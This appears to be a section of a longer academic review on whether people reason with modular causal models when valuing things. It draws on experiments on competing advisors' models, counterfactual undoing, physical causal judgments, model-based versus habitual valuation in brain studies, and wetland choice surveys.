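In public debates, people often hear two causal stories and are asked to act on one. Ambuehl and Thysen (2025), in *Choice with Competing Models*, recreated this situation in a laboratory. In each round, a participant chose how much to invest and earned the resulting payoff minus the investment. Two other features might be causes of the payoff, steps between the investment and the payoff, or symptoms. Two advisors each proposed a causal model, in words and as a diagram, and recommended the investment that would be best if that model were correct. The participant had to follow one of the advisors.

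Participants could check the models against 18 charts of simulated data. Six showed the correlation between two features, and the other twelve showed the correlation between two features with a third held fixed. For example, if an advisor says that investment affects the payoff only through feature C, investment and payoff may still be correlated overall. But a correlation between them among cases with the same level of C would show that the advisor is wrong.

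About three fifths of the participants consistently rejected models that conflicted with the data, including conflicts that appeared only when a third feature was held fixed. Another fifth noticed only conflicts with the simple correlations, and half of them did so only when a model proposed a direct effect that the data didn't show. The remaining fifth made no consistent use of the data. Tripling the stakes, to as much as $90, changed none of this. Ambuehl and Thysen attribute the failures to limited motivation, but the lack of improvement at higher stakes makes limited ability seem the likelier explanation.

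The successful participants mostly worked out which correlations the two models differed on and looked at the charts of those correlations. They could have estimated the best investment from a chart of investment against payoff, but few opened it and almost nobody relied on it alone. When both models were wrong, participants tended to follow the one that conflicted with fewer correlations, even if the other's recommendation was closer to the best investment. They seem to have judged the models more by their causal explanations than by the expected payoff. Like Saito and Shimazaki's participants, they were better at identifying the causal structure than at estimating quantities.

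Some economists assume that people adopt whichever model promises them most. To see how that differs from caution, suppose advisors A and B make these predictions:

| | If A's model is correct | If B's model is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Follow A | $12 | $3 |
| Follow B | $8 | $9 |

A person attracted by the best promise follows A, because it promises $12. A cautious person follows B, because she will then get at least $8. In the main experiment, only about a fifth of participants ever based a choice on the promises, and nearly all of them were cautious. When Ambuehl and Thysen restricted access to the models and the data, two thirds chose cautiously and a third followed the best promise.

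Even the third who followed the best promise may not have been thinking wishfully. Each advisor announced what a participant would earn by following either recommendation, so A would have announced $12 and $8, and B would have announced $9 and $3. Anyone who compares these lists without considering which model each figure is based on will think A is better in every way. When Ambuehl and Thysen presented the payoffs the way experiments on risk usually do, the share following the best promise fell to a tenth.

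These participants rejected strangers' models of features that the participants had no reason to care about. The experiment shows that many people can test a causal structure before acting on it, which is more than the weight claim requires. It doesn't show that they would test a model they already believed, or one about their own diet or politics.

### Models that people build unprompted

Outside such experiments, people usually have to decide what to put in a causal model. In *Constructing causal stories*, Shin, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied how people do this while learning to predict what will happen when physical objects interact. A person might learn only which visible features go with which outcomes, or she might form a causal story about what produces those outcomes, including properties she can't see, and forget details that play no part in it. Both methods can give the same predictions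 during learning, so Shin and colleagues looked at the mistakes people made afterwards.

In three experiments, participants' memories, their predictions and their guesses about new situations fitted the causal account better than the alternative. People forgot or misremembered details that they hadn't needed for their task, and were uncertain what would happen when those details began to matter. Since nobody had asked them to build a causal model, the results make it less likely that people reason causally only when an experimenter gives them a diagram. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks show the disadvantages of leaving details out more directly than the advantages, such as faster learning.

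The task determined what participants had to predict, and so what was worth remembering. In these experiments, then, goals influenced causal models, whereas the feature claim requires the reverse. Shin and colleagues cite a study by Kinney and Lombrozo in which people could infer what someone valued from how detailed that person's causal explanation was.

### Varying what people can change separately

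Meder and Hagmayer's first experiment comes closest to varying separability itself. A new substance let students in the direct groups activate gene A without affecting gene B, but in the chain group it usually activated both. However, every unit of vaccine counted the same, and each gene always produced 100 units, so the students did not have to weigh one gene against the other.

In the other experiments, researchers varied what participants knew about the available actions, or which causal models they had to judge, but didn't test whether being able to change one feature without the other creates a preference between them. Ambuehl and Thysen's participants, for instance, could control only their investment, and the two additional features were useful to them only as clues to the payoff.

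A small change to the bacteria could test the feature claim. Gene A could produce a vaccine against one disease and gene B a vaccine against another, and students would not be told how much each is worth. The experimenter would have to remove substance W, which already lets everyone activate B alone, and make L always activate both genes. He would ask students how many doses of one vaccine they would give up for a dose of the other, then announce the new substance and ask again. If the feature claim is right, students who learn that the substance activates A alone should settle on a tradeoff they didn't have before, while students who learn that it activates both genes should not.

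## Experiments on whether people imagine changes one at a time

Before the experimenter announces the new substance, no student has seen one gene active without the other. Yet a student may have to imagine one active alone to say how many doses of one vaccine she would give up for the other. The simulation claim can be true only if people can do this. Similarly, a woman deciding what a wetland would be worth without birds has to imagine the birds gone without also imagining the marsh drained or the water poisoned.

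### Leaving the causes alone

Sloman and Lagnado (2002), in *Counterfactual Undoing in Deterministic Causal Reasoning*, gave students at the University of Texas a short list of facts: A causes B and C, B and C each cause D, and D definitely occurred. Nothing else could have led to D, so A must have occurred too. They asked whether A would have occurred if B had not. Someone who treats the absence of B as an intervention disregards the link from A to B, infers nothing about A, and answers yes. Of the students who read this version, 79 per cent said yes. When the list said "if A then B" instead of "A causes B", 36 per cent did.

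A student who ignored the supposition about B would also have said yes. Another experiment makes that explanation less likely. Sloman and Lagnado told 78 students at Brown University that every rocketship has a component A that causes a component B to operate. One group was asked whether A would still operate if B were not operating, and 68 per cent said yes. The other group was asked whether A would still operate if B were prevented from operating, and 89 per cent said yes. Hardly anyone in either group thought B would operate without A, so the students understood that A was the cause.

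*Do We "do"?*, a better-known 2005 article by the same two psychologists, also showed that people reason back to causes more when they imagine observing that something is absent than when they imagine someone preventing it. So the wording of a question about a birdless wetland matters. "Suppose there were no birds" leaves the woman to think of a reason, while "suppose the council put up nets to keep the birds out" gives her one that has nothing to do with the water.

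### Reasoning back to causes

Most of us would say that if a cat that fell into a pond had stayed dry, it probably wouldn't have fallen in. This kind of reasoning, from an imagined effect to its cause, is called backtracking. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed the do notation, treats every counterfactual supposition as an intervention, which rules out backtracking. In experiments summarised on PhilArchive, the psychologist Lance Rips (2010) compared two theories based on causal networks and found that neither correctly predicted people's backtracking.

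Lucas and Kemp, in *An improved probabilistic account of counterfactual reasoning*, keep most of Pearl's model but let the outside influences differ between the real world and the imagined one. If u is the actual value of an outside influence and u′ its value in the imagined world, then

P(u′ | u) = s · [u′ = u] + (1 − s) · P(u′),

where the square bracket is 1 if the two values match and 0 if they don't. In other words, the person keeps the actual value with probability s, and otherwise draws a new one according to how common each value usually is. Pearl's model is the special case where s is 1.

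In one example, somebody cooks bacon on 90 per cent of days, and the smoke reaches the alarm on 90 per cent of the days when she does. Today she cooked bacon and the alarm went off. Would she have cooked bacon if the alarm had been silent? If s is 0.5, the imagined day includes bacon with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, and has air currents that carry smoke to the alarm with the same probability. The probability of bacon with a silent alarm is therefore 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, and the probability of a silent alarm is 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. Dividing the first by the second gives a 49 per cent chance that she cooked bacon, given a silent alarm. If someone had disabled the alarm, its silence would not be evidence about whether she cooked bacon, and the chance would stay at 95 per cent. Pearl's model gives a 100 per cent chance of bacon in both cases.

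Lucas and Kemp tested people with stories about hormones in mice. In one story, hormone A leads to B, B leads to C, and one mouse has all three. Participants were more likely to say that the mouse would still have A if a special feed had prevented B than if they had merely observed that B was absent. Across all the experiments, the value of s that best fitted the answers was 0.53.

People were also unsure about features that should not have changed. In another story, a mouse had two rare and unrelated hormones, A and B, and participants judged whether it would still have B if it had lacked A. Lucas and Kemp converted their answers and confidence ratings into probabilities, which averaged 0.72 when participants imagined that a special feed had prevented A and 0.53 when they imagined observing that A was absent. Pearl's model predicts 1 in both cases. But other participants, who were never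 told that the mouse had B, gave averages of 0.46 and 0.41, when the rarity of B should have put both near 0.1. People's answers were evidently drawn towards the middle of the scale, so 0.72 may understate how confident they were that the mouse would still have B. Lucas and Kemp also excluded 47 of the 111 people who answered the counterfactual questions, because they gave a wrong answer to at least one question that the story had settled. The less attentive participants might have kept even fewer facts fixed.

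### What one effect says about another

The gap between 0.72 and 0.53 is a small violation of the causal Markov condition, which Hausman and Woodward defend. In the story, neither hormone affects the other and they share no cause, so observing that A is absent should not change the probability of B. Lucas and Kemp suggest that some participants assumed a hidden cause of both.

Rottman and Hastie (2014) reviewed many experiments on causal networks and found that such violations are common. Suppose a full wetland has an 80 per cent chance of attracting frogs, whether or not it attracts birds. Someone who knows the wetland is full should still estimate 80 per cent after learning that there are no birds. In experiments with this structure, people tend to lower their estimate.

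Park and Sloman (2013) found more violations when the same mechanism linked a cause to both its effects than when different mechanisms did. In the wetland case, birds and frogs might both need clean water, so the absence of birds would be a reason to worry about the frogs, but not to doubt that the wetland still holds back floods. Someone who reasons like this has added a feature, clean water, that the experimenter left out, and her larger model may be modular. Park and Sloman's comparison gives this explanation some independent support, because the violations varied with the mechanism. Such support matters because it is easy to explain away any violation by inventing a hidden cause.

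Markov violations are a problem for the simulation claim mainly when people confuse intervening with observing. If nets keep the birds out, the birds' absence isn't evidence about the water, so the woman has no reason to change her mind about the frogs. If she changes it anyway, she isn't imagining one change at a time.

### Removing a ball from the scene

The experiments so far asked people to imagine a change. Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues (2021), in *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events*, argue that people also imagine changes when asked only what caused what. In a typical trial, a participant watches billiard ball A hit ball B and B roll through a gate, then judges whether A caused B to go through. According to the model, she imagines the scene without A several times, with slight variations because she is unsure where B was heading. If B misses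 the gate in nine runs out of ten, she gives A a score of 0.9 for "whether-causation". She also considers "how-causation", which is whether B would have gone through at least slightly differently if A had been nudged. The full model also includes whether A was sufficient for the outcome and whether it was a robust cause.

The best evidence for the model comes from pairs of clips that show the same events but differ in what would have happened without A. For example, an experimenter could create such a pair by placing an obstacle on the path B would have taken in one clip. Gerstenberg and colleagues found that participants' causal judgments differed greatly within pairs, which is hard to explain if people consider only the collision. In an earlier study, Gerstenberg, Peterson, Goodman and colleagues recorded where people looked while judging clips like these. Participants' eyes followed the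 path B would have taken without A, although nobody had asked them to imagine it. The more certain they were that the outcome would have been different, the stronger their causal judgments were.

These clips had only two or three balls. In *Causal judgments in complex situations*, Lu, Bechlivanidis and Gerstenberg used up to twelve. They showed the same 20 clips to three groups of 50 people. One group judged whether B would have gone through the gate without A, another judged whether A influenced how B went through, and the third judged whether A caused it. On a scale from 0 to 100, certainty about what would have happened without A fell from 90 with two balls to 62 with twelve, while certainty about A's influence fell only from 87 to 78.

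As the number of balls grew, people's answers about what would have happened without A agreed less with the model's simulations and came to match the other group's answers about influence almost perfectly. Lu and colleagues suspect that people stopped simulating and instead checked whether a chain of collisions led from A to B. This shortcut often works, because the two kinds of causation usually go together in randomly generated clips. This evidence is tentative, since there were only four clips for each number of balls. But even across all the clips, judgments about influence alone predicted the causal judgments almost as well (a correlation of 0.935) as they did when combined with judgments about what would have happened (0.941).

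People can simulate a scene with one feature removed, and sometimes do so unprompted, but they may stop when there is too much to keep track of. This is a problem for the simulation claim if the claim is meant to cover all value judgments, since a wetland involves far more than twelve interacting things. But the woman doesn't need to follow each bird's flight path. A model with four or five features, such as water, reeds, insects and birds, may be simple enough to run, though the billiard experiments don't show whether she would run it when deciding what she wants.

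### Disconnecting a link

Removing an object from a scene is different from changing one of its features. Quillien, Bramley and Lucas, in *Productive causation and compositionality*, illustrate the difference with a story about two children. Suzy throws a rock at a bottle, Billy could catch the rock but doesn't, and the bottle breaks. Changing what either child does would save the bottle. Removing Suzy would also save it, but removing Billy would not. Quillien and colleagues think this is why people say that Suzy caused the breakage and Billy only allowed it.

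A standard structural equation doesn't contain enough information to predict the result of disconnecting something. Consider two gardens with these rules:

birds := wetland × (dog tied up)

birds := wetland × (feeder full)

Each rule multiplies two features that are either 1 or 0, so the equations have the same form and respond the same way when someone sets a feature. But if we remove the dog altogether, the birds stay, and if we remove the feeder, they leave. To predict this, a person has to know that a loose dog drives birds off, that a full feeder attracts them, and how such influences combine. Quillien and colleagues call the rule for combining them an integration function. It can take any number of causes, including ones that nobody has added yet.

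The experiments tested the idea with simple machines made of coloured nodes. In one experiment, a light came on only if two nodes, G and P, were each the right colour, so changing either one would switch it off. Participants had also seen each node connected to the light by itself, when G could turn it on but P could not. When the full machine was on, participants most often said that G's colour *caused* the light to be on. They most often said that P's colour made no difference, and almost as often that it *allowed* the light to be on. An account that considers only changes of colour predicts no difference between the nodes.

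Another experiment reversed the question. Quillien and colleagues told 84 people that one node's colour caused the light to be on and that another's allowed it. When they then showed each node connected to the light by itself, 71 people predicted that the node that had "caused" it would turn the light on, and 54 predicted this for the node that had "allowed" it. The results suggest that people think about connections as well as values, although they are preferences between verbs, and people differed a lot in the verbs they chose.

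This matters for the wetland because the nest boxes are a new cause. Before the trial, the woman's rule for birds included only the wetland, so she couldn't use it alone to predict what would happen if somebody added boxes. To predict that, she needs some idea of how different sources of nesting space combine. Many of her beliefs about what can be changed separately may come from this kind of general knowledge rather than from a model of this particular site. The feature claim would then have to cover not only actions that set features to new values but also actions that add or cut causal links.

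### Facts that people change first

People also change some facts in imagination more readily than others. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1982) told people about a Mr Jones, who died in a car crash on his way home. In the version where he took an unusual route, people tended to imagine him taking his normal one. In the version where he left work at an unusual time, they tended to imagine him leaving at the normal time. In *The Rational Imagination* (2005), Ruth Byrne describes several such regularities, including that people more readily mentally undo actions than failures to act, and events within someone's control than events outside it.

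We would expect the last of these if the feature claim were true. If people mostly imagine changes to things that somebody can control, they will have more practice at judging those things separately, and may form clearer preferences about them. But Mr Jones's unusual route was no easier to change than his usual one would have been, so control can't be the only influence on which changes people imagine. Lucas and Kemp point out that their model could represent these differences by giving each outside influence its own value of s.

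In *Causal Explanation and Fact Mutability in Counterfactual Reasoning*, Dehghani, Iliev and Kaufmann report experimental evidence for two tendencies that can work against a pure intervention. One is the desire to explain the imagined change. For example, on a dry day when Bill has no umbrella, the sentence "If Bill were carrying an umbrella, it would not be raining" is true if we treat the umbrella as an intervention, because handing Bill an umbrella doesn't make it rain. Many readers will still hesitate, because they look for a reason why he would have one. The other tendency is to keep some facts fixed more readily than others, whatever their place in the causal model.

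This account may explain why people answer the same question about a birdless wetland differently. A birdwatcher who can't imagine clean water without birds may decide that the water is dirty. A hydrologist who is sure the water is clean may decide that a disease killed the birds. If they value the wetland differently, it may be because they are imagining different places, not because they want different things.

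### Outcomes that people don't believe

Telling people what to imagine doesn't guarantee that they will imagine it. In *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination* (2018), Ryazanov and colleagues report seven studies of moral dilemmas with 968 participants. Such dilemmas usually state the outcome as certain, for instance that pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley will stop it and save five people. The researchers found that participants replaced the stated outcomes with their own estimates of what would probably happen, and these estimates influenced their moral judgments. Two dilemmas meant to differ only in a moral feature can therefore also differ in how likely people think the plan is to work.

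The woman in the earlier example values the wetland at 10 for itself and thriving birds at 100. An interviewer asks what a restored wetland would be worth to her if no birds came. If she still thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that they would come, she will answer 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 30, and the interviewer will conclude that she values the wetland itself three times as much as she does.

Backtracking pushes the answer the other way. Suppose many people share her values, and those who reason back to a cause imagine a poisoned marsh worth nothing. If people backtrack as often as the students in the rocketship experiment, 32 per cent will do so when told only that there are no birds, and the average answer will be 6.8. If they are told that nets keep the birds out, only 11 per cent will backtrack, and the average will be 8.9. An interviewer can reduce both errors by saying what keeps the birds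 away and asking people how likely they think the birds would be to come anyway.

The same problem affects Moore's isolation test and the test of the feature claim that begins by presenting a tradeoff as pure fantasy. In the latter, a woman who readily says how many hectares of wetland she would give up for ten pairs of birds may not have accepted that area and birds can change separately. If she is valuing an ordinary wetland with some birds in it, her quick answer isn't evidence that she already had the separate preference.

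People should backtrack less when making ordinary choices, because they know they are the ones making the change. Their causal thinking seems fairly modular when the system is small and the source of the change is clear, and less modular when they have to supply the reason for a change themselves.

Even then, people may care about more than the expected effect of an action. Vasilyeva, Blanchard and Lombrozo (2018), in *Stable Causal Relationships Are Better Causal Relationships*, asked people to imagine studying lizard-like animals on another planet. In both versions of the story, eating a plant raised the animals' risk of sore antennae by about 40 percentage points on average. In the first version, the increase was about the same whatever water the animals drank. In the second, it was more than 80 points for animals that drank salty water and almost zero for those that drank fresh water.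 People were less willing to say that the plant causes sore antennae in the second version. A further experiment suggested that people may see stable causes as better guides to action.

If so, the woman might offer more for a wetland that helps birds a little every year than for one that helps them a lot in wet years and not at all in dry ones, even if both bring the same number of birds on average. This wouldn't necessarily be a mistake, since she may expect the climate to change. But someone who knew only her belief about the average effect would predict equal offers, and might wrongly conclude that she valued something else about the first wetland.

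Among these experiments, only the study by Ryazanov and colleagues measured what people wanted. The others measured people's judgments about what would happen or what caused what. An experimenter could measure both in the same people and check whether the errors match. For example, those who think a birdless wetland must be poisoned should also put the lowest price on it, and should raise that price once they hear about the nets.

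## Brain and memory studies of simulated value

When a woman says what a restored wetland is worth to her, she may have worked out the value by imagining one, or she may be recalling a value she settled on years ago. Both methods could give the same figure, so her answer doesn't show which one she used. Neuroscientists and psychologists have tried to tell the two apart by changing something after people or animals have finished learning, and by observing brain activity while they choose.

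### When the result is no longer wanted

In model-based valuation, a person or animal works out an action's value from its likely results and how desirable those results are now. In model-free valuation, the learner looks up a stored value for the action that summarises past rewards. Q-learning, the method Aronowitz uses, is model-free.

In the outcome-devaluation test, a rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. Suppose the pellets are worth 10 to it. The experimenter then feeds it pellets away from the lever and makes it sick, so that pellets are now worth −5. If the rat values the lever by thinking of pellets, the lever is immediately worth −5 to it. If it has stored the value 10, the lever is still worth 10 until the rat presses it and eats a pellet. With a learning rate of 0.1, one bad pellet lowers the stored value only to 10 + 0.1 × (−5 − 10) = 8.5. When the experimenter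 tests whether the rat still presses the lever, no food is given, so that the rat can't learn from tasting it.

*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026) describes a gentler version. Before each test, the mice could drink for 45 minutes, on one day the flavour they had been earning with the lever and on another day a different flavour. Mice with little training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had earned, so they were taking account of what the lever would bring. After many repetitions in a stable setting, however, an action can become a habit, which doesn't require the animal to simulate anything and may persist when its result is worthless.

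Experiments may overstate how often this happens. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn that if a researcher fails to make the result undesirable, people who pursue it because they still want it will appear to be acting out of habit. Similarly, a woman who still offers 60 for the wetland after reading about the nest boxes may be repeating an old figure, or she may not believe the trial.

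Devaluation also differs from the nest-box trial, where the woman wants birds as much as ever once the boxes are up but the wetland no longer affects them. An experimenter would recreate this for the rat by keeping the pellets appetising and delivering them whether or not it pressed. A rat could pass the devaluation test just by remembering that pressing goes with pellets, without any sense of what would happen if it didn't press.

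### A mixture of planning and habit

People seem to use both methods. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, studied a two-step game. Players first choose left or right. Left usually leads to room X and right to room Y, but each leads to the other room 30% of the time. In either room, the player then picks one of two options, whose chances of paying out change slowly during the game.

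Suppose going left leads to room X with probability 0.7 and room Y with probability 0.3, and going right reverses these probabilities. A player goes left, ends up in Y, and wins. A model-free player becomes more likely to go left again, because he won after going left. A model-based player concludes that Y is a good room to be in. If she now thinks her chance of winning is 0.7 in Y and 0.4 in X, her overall chance is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.49 if she goes left and 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.61 if she goes right, so she switches to going right.

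Daw and colleagues found both model-based and model-free influences in people's choices and in the activity of the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain. Many researchers had taken this activity as a purely model-free signal of whether a reward was better or worse than expected. The mixture of the two influences in the brain signal matched the mixture in behaviour.

The proportions may not carry over to other decisions. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* reports simulations in which planning didn't improve performance in this game, so the players had little reason to plan. The model-free part of the mixture is also open to question. *Hybrid neural-cognitive models* (2026) analyses a large dataset on how people learn from rewards and finds that successful models need several flexible memories of the past. This casts doubt on the simplest idea of stored value, in which people only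 adjust a running prediction of reward. But it isn't evidence for simulation, because someone can consult a detailed memory without imagining anything new.

### Foods that nobody had tasted

A person can't recall the value of something she has never come across. Shohamy and Daw (2015), in *Integrating memories to guide decisions*, give the example of tea jelly, which was used in a brain-imaging experiment in London in 2013. The researchers invented 13 foods by combining familiar ones, such as avocado and raspberry in a smoothie. One group of 19 people tasted some of the ingredients but none of the combinations.

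The researchers relied on repetition suppression, which is the tendency of brain cells to respond less strongly to something they have just responded to. A scanner can't pick out individual cells, but it can detect the weaker overall response. The reasoning went as follows:

1. Participants learned to associate abstract shapes with the foods. When a shape appeared in the scanner, they imagined the food that went with it.
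2. Sometimes they imagined tea just before tea jelly, and sometimes an unrelated ingredient, such as avocado.
3. If imagining tea jelly reactivates the cells that represent tea, the response to tea jelly should be weaker after tea than after avocado.

Early in the session, it was weaker in both the medial prefrontal cortex, which is active in many studies of value, and the hippocampus, which is important for memory. People seemed to be building the new food out of memories of its parts. The name "tea jelly" might have been enough to bring tea to mind, but a second group, who had tasted each combination once, knew the same names and showed less suppression. (The difference was clear in the hippocampus and borderline in the prefrontal cortex.)

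The effect also faded in the first group during the session, although they still hadn't tasted the combinations. After imagining tea jelly several times, they apparently no longer had to put it together from its parts. Dabas, Bruckner and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from imagined experiences via an endogenous prediction error*, found something similar when participants repeatedly chose between acquaintances and imagined meeting them. Participants came to prefer the acquaintances whose imagined meetings were unexpectedly pleasant.

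Simulation can therefore produce the stored values that people later look up. This complicates the proposal to test the simulation claim by occupying people's imagination with another task. If a woman worked out the value of wetlands last year by imagining them, distracting her today might not change her answer.

The food experiment gives only indirect evidence about valuation. The researchers measured suppression in trials where they told people to imagine a food, and had them choose between foods in separate trials. Suppression between ingredients of the same combination was stronger in participants who valued the new foods more, which suggests that constructing a food and valuing it are connected. But tea is an ingredient of tea jelly, not a cause of it, so participants had to combine two remembered tastes, whereas someone valuing a wetland's restoration has to work out what else it would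 change.

### Value inferred through a link

Sensory preconditioning comes closer to that, because the animal has to link one event to another. A rat first experiences cue A followed by cue B, without food. Later, B comes with food and A doesn't appear. In the final test, the rat gets A alone and usually goes to the food cup, although A has never come with food.

Jones, Esber and colleagues (2012), in *Orbitofrontal cortex supports behavior and learning using inferred but not cached values*, examined the role of the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. Inactivating this region during the final test abolished the rats' extra response to A but didn't affect their response to B, according to the summary in *Orbitofrontal neurons signal sensory associations underlying model-based inference*. B had come with food, so the rats could rely on a cached value for it, which is one they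 had already computed and stored. Jones and colleagues concluded that the region is needed for working values out and not for signalling value in general.

Hart, Sharpe and colleagues (2020), in *Responding to preconditioned cues is devaluation sensitive and requires orbitofrontal cortex*, silenced the orbitofrontal cortex while rats were learning that B followed A, before any food was introduced. These rats later responded no more to A than to a control cue. The researchers also gave a devaluation test to 13 rats whose orbitofrontal cortex had worked normally throughout. Immediately after eating the pellets, some of these rats got an injection that made them sick, while the others got it a day later. At the start of the next test, the first group responded less to A than the second. They had never experienced A with either pellets or sickness, so their response must have depended on how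 they now valued the food.

Studies of people provide similar evidence. In *Interactions between human orbitofrontal cortex and hippocampus support model-based inference*, when participants saw a cue like A, activity in their orbitofrontal cortex carried information about both B and the reward. *Targeted Stimulation of an Orbitofrontal Network Disrupts Decisions* reports that magnetic stimulation of a network including this region impaired responses that required people to infer an outcome, but not responses they could base on experience.

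### Working out values in advance

People can also come to prefer A without inferring anything at the moment of choice. Wimmer and Shohamy (2012), in *Preference by Association*, scanned people while they learned that certain images earned money. The rewards reactivated memories of images that had earlier appeared with the rewarded ones, and some of the value spread to those earlier images. People later tended to choose them even though they had never earned anything. By the same process, a woman who has always seen birds at wetlands might grow fond of wetlands as she grows fond of birds. She could stay fond of wetlands after hearing the news about nest boxes, because her fondness never depended on a belief that wetlands bring birds.

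Shohamy and Daw point out that choices don't generally reveal when the brain processed the information behind them. In *'Online' integration of sensory and fear memories*, rats learned to associate a sound with a light, and then the light with a shock. The evidence suggested that they mostly combined the two memories during training, not when they heard the sound again.

This explanation fits Hart's rats less well. If they had given A a value of its own while B was earning food, that value should have survived the later devaluation. They could, however, have inferred a direct link between A and the food before the test, and only checked during it whether they still wanted food.

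Nicholas, Daw and Shohamy (2025), in *Proactive and reactive construction of memory-based preferences*, looked for both kinds of timing in the same 39 people. Participants learned which images followed which, then that some of the later images earned money, and finally chose between the earlier images. The images were faces, scenes and objects, which produce distinguishable patterns of brain activity. If someone is looking at a rewarded face and her brain activity also resembles the pattern for scenes, she is probably remembering the scene that came before it.

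Participants who retrieved these memories while learning about the rewards could use the result later. Decisions were more accurate, and perhaps slightly faster, for pairs of images where more retrieval happened early relative to during the choice. When two different images had led to the same rewarded one, the right memory was harder to retrieve early, and participants relied more on retrieval during the choice. Nicholas and colleagues conclude that people tend to work out values in advance when this is easy, and leave more of the work until later when it isn't.

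### Slow choices between familiar foods

People may need to construct some of the value they place on even familiar options. Bakkour, Palombo and colleagues (2019), in *The hippocampus supports deliberation during value-based decisions*, had 30 young adults bid on foods in an auction and then choose one food from each of 150 pairs in a brain scanner. Participants took longer to choose when they had bid similar amounts for both foods. The hippocampus was more active during longer choices, including in parts that were active when the same people recognised objects they had seen before. This relation was weaker when they judged whether a cloud of dots was mostly blue or mostly yellow, although harder colour judgements also took longer.

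A second experiment tested whether people need the hippocampus for these choices. Six patients with amnesia, who had damage to the hippocampus and nearby tissue, judged the dots as quickly and accurately as 14 healthy people. But they took almost twice as long to choose between foods, and their choices agreed less with their earlier ratings. If they had only been looking up a stored value for each food, the damage shouldn't have slowed them so much. Bakkour and colleagues suggest that the patients were trying and failing to produce the evidence that would settle a close choice.

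However, the patients still mostly chose the foods they had rated higher, so they must still have had some sense of the foods' value. Bakkour and colleagues also can't say which process the patients lacked. A healthy person choosing between crisps and chocolate might imagine eating each one, which is clearly simulation, but she might instead remember the last time she had them or compare them on saltiness, which is less clearly simulation.

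*Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* (2024) reanalyses the choices of the 30 young adults and finds that the foods' values shifted during the session. It attributes the shifts to people constructing values as they deliberate. But choosing may also change what is stored in memory. In *Decisions bias future choices by modifying hippocampal associative memories*, Luettgau, Tempelmann and colleagues (2020) had people choose repeatedly between images they had learned to associate with reward, without showing them any outcomes. Participants came to prefer the images they had chosen to others of equal value, and the choices changed how the hippocampus represented the link between image and reward.

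### From a learned link to a causal model

These studies count against the claim that every valuation uses simulation, since habits and spreading value can both guide choices without any simulation at the time. They fit a narrower claim better, since people seem to construct values when they have none stored, as with tea jelly, and probably also when familiar options are close in value. But the brain studies offer much less support for the part of the simulation claim about what kind of model people use.

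Sensory preconditioning would work equally well whether the rats took A to be a sign of B or a cause of it. Hagmayer and Sloman's participants could tell signs from causes when choosing, but none of these brain studies shows that people or rats did so when they inferred the value of a cue.

A learner may not keep the steps of a sequence separate. Suppose the woman has often seen wetlands followed by reeds, and reeds followed by birds. She could remember each step, or only that birds eventually turn up at 70 per cent of wetlands, a kind of summary called a successor representation. Either memory would lead her to expect birds at a new wetland. Suppose the council then cuts all the reeds. If she remembers each step, she can override the one from wetlands to reeds, as a modular causal model requires, and predict that the birds will stay away. The summary has no separate step to override, so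 she would keep expecting birds until she had seen enough wetlands without them. Nicholas and colleagues say that their experiment can't distinguish the two forms of memory, because only one step separated each image from the next.

The simulation claim also requires value judgements and tradeoff choices to come from the same model. Participants in the London experiment and in Bakkour's put a price on foods and also chose between them, so researchers can compare the two measures in the same people. But a choice between two whole foods doesn't show how much of one feature a person would give up for another. The options in *Computing Value from Quality and Quantity in Human Decision-Making* vary in two features, but the amount of something doesn't cause its quality, so a mistaken causal belief couldn't distort both measures in the same way.

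None of these studies compares how people value a feature with how they trade it off against another that they believe it causes. Researchers making this comparison would have to allow for Luettgau's finding that choosing changes later preferences. If every participant traded hectares for birds first and then priced the wetland, the two answers might agree because the first had influenced the second. Asking separate groups the same questions in opposite orders would show how large that influence is.

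## Surveys that measure tradeoffs between causally linked features

Environmental economists often ask people to trade one feature against another that it may cause, because governments want to know what the public would pay for cleaner rivers or more wildlife. These have no market price, so economists use surveys, which can also measure how much people value things they will never use. The main weakness of these surveys, according to MARBEFES's *Guidelines for the application of Stated Preference methods* (2026), written for a European project on marine life, is that people state their preferences in a hypothetical market.

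### How a choice experiment works

In a discrete choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between options described by several features and a price. A question about the wetland might look like this:

| | Plan A | Plan B | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wetland restored | 20 hectares | 40 hectares | 0 |
| Breeding pairs of birds | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| Yearly cost to your household | $20 | $10 | $0 |

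The researcher usually assumes that people judge each plan by a weighted sum of its features, plus some random error, and finds the weights that best fit their choices. Suppose these are 0.02 for a hectare, 0.04 for a pair of birds and −0.05 for a dollar of cost. Willingness to pay for a feature is its weight divided by the weight on cost, with the sign reversed. A hectare is worth 0.02 / 0.05 = $0.40 a year and a pair of birds 0.04 / 0.05 = $0.80. Plan A is worth 8 + 24 − 20 = $12 more than no change, and Plan B is worth 16 + 8 − 10 = $14 more.

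To estimate separate weights, the researcher has to vary the features independently, which produces some odd options, such as Plan B, which has twice as much wetland as Plan A but a third of the birds. A woman who thinks each hectare brings half a pair would expect 20 pairs under Plan B, and she may not believe the table. Suppose she values a hectare at $0.40 and a pair at $0.80, and expects the number of pairs to be the average of the table's figure and her own. She will then choose as if a hectare were worth 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.25 = $0.60 and a pair 0.80 × 0.5 = $0.40. The researcher will conclude that she values a hectare more than a pair of birds, when she values the pair twice as much.

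Removing the birds from the table doesn't solve the problem. She would infer the effect on birds herself and pay 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.5 = $0.80 for a hectare. A neighbour who values the wetland itself at $0.80 a hectare and cares nothing for birds would make the same choices.

### Adding a cause to the list

In *Attribute causality in environmental choice modelling*, Blamey, Bennett and colleagues (2002) came close to testing the weight claim in the field. They prepared two versions of a survey about clearing vegetation in Queensland. Both versions listed effects on the health of ecosystems, and one also listed a feature that causes such effects. When the cause was listed, people were willing to pay 34 per cent less to save an endangered species, but their willingness to pay for a whole package of policies did not differ significantly between the versions.

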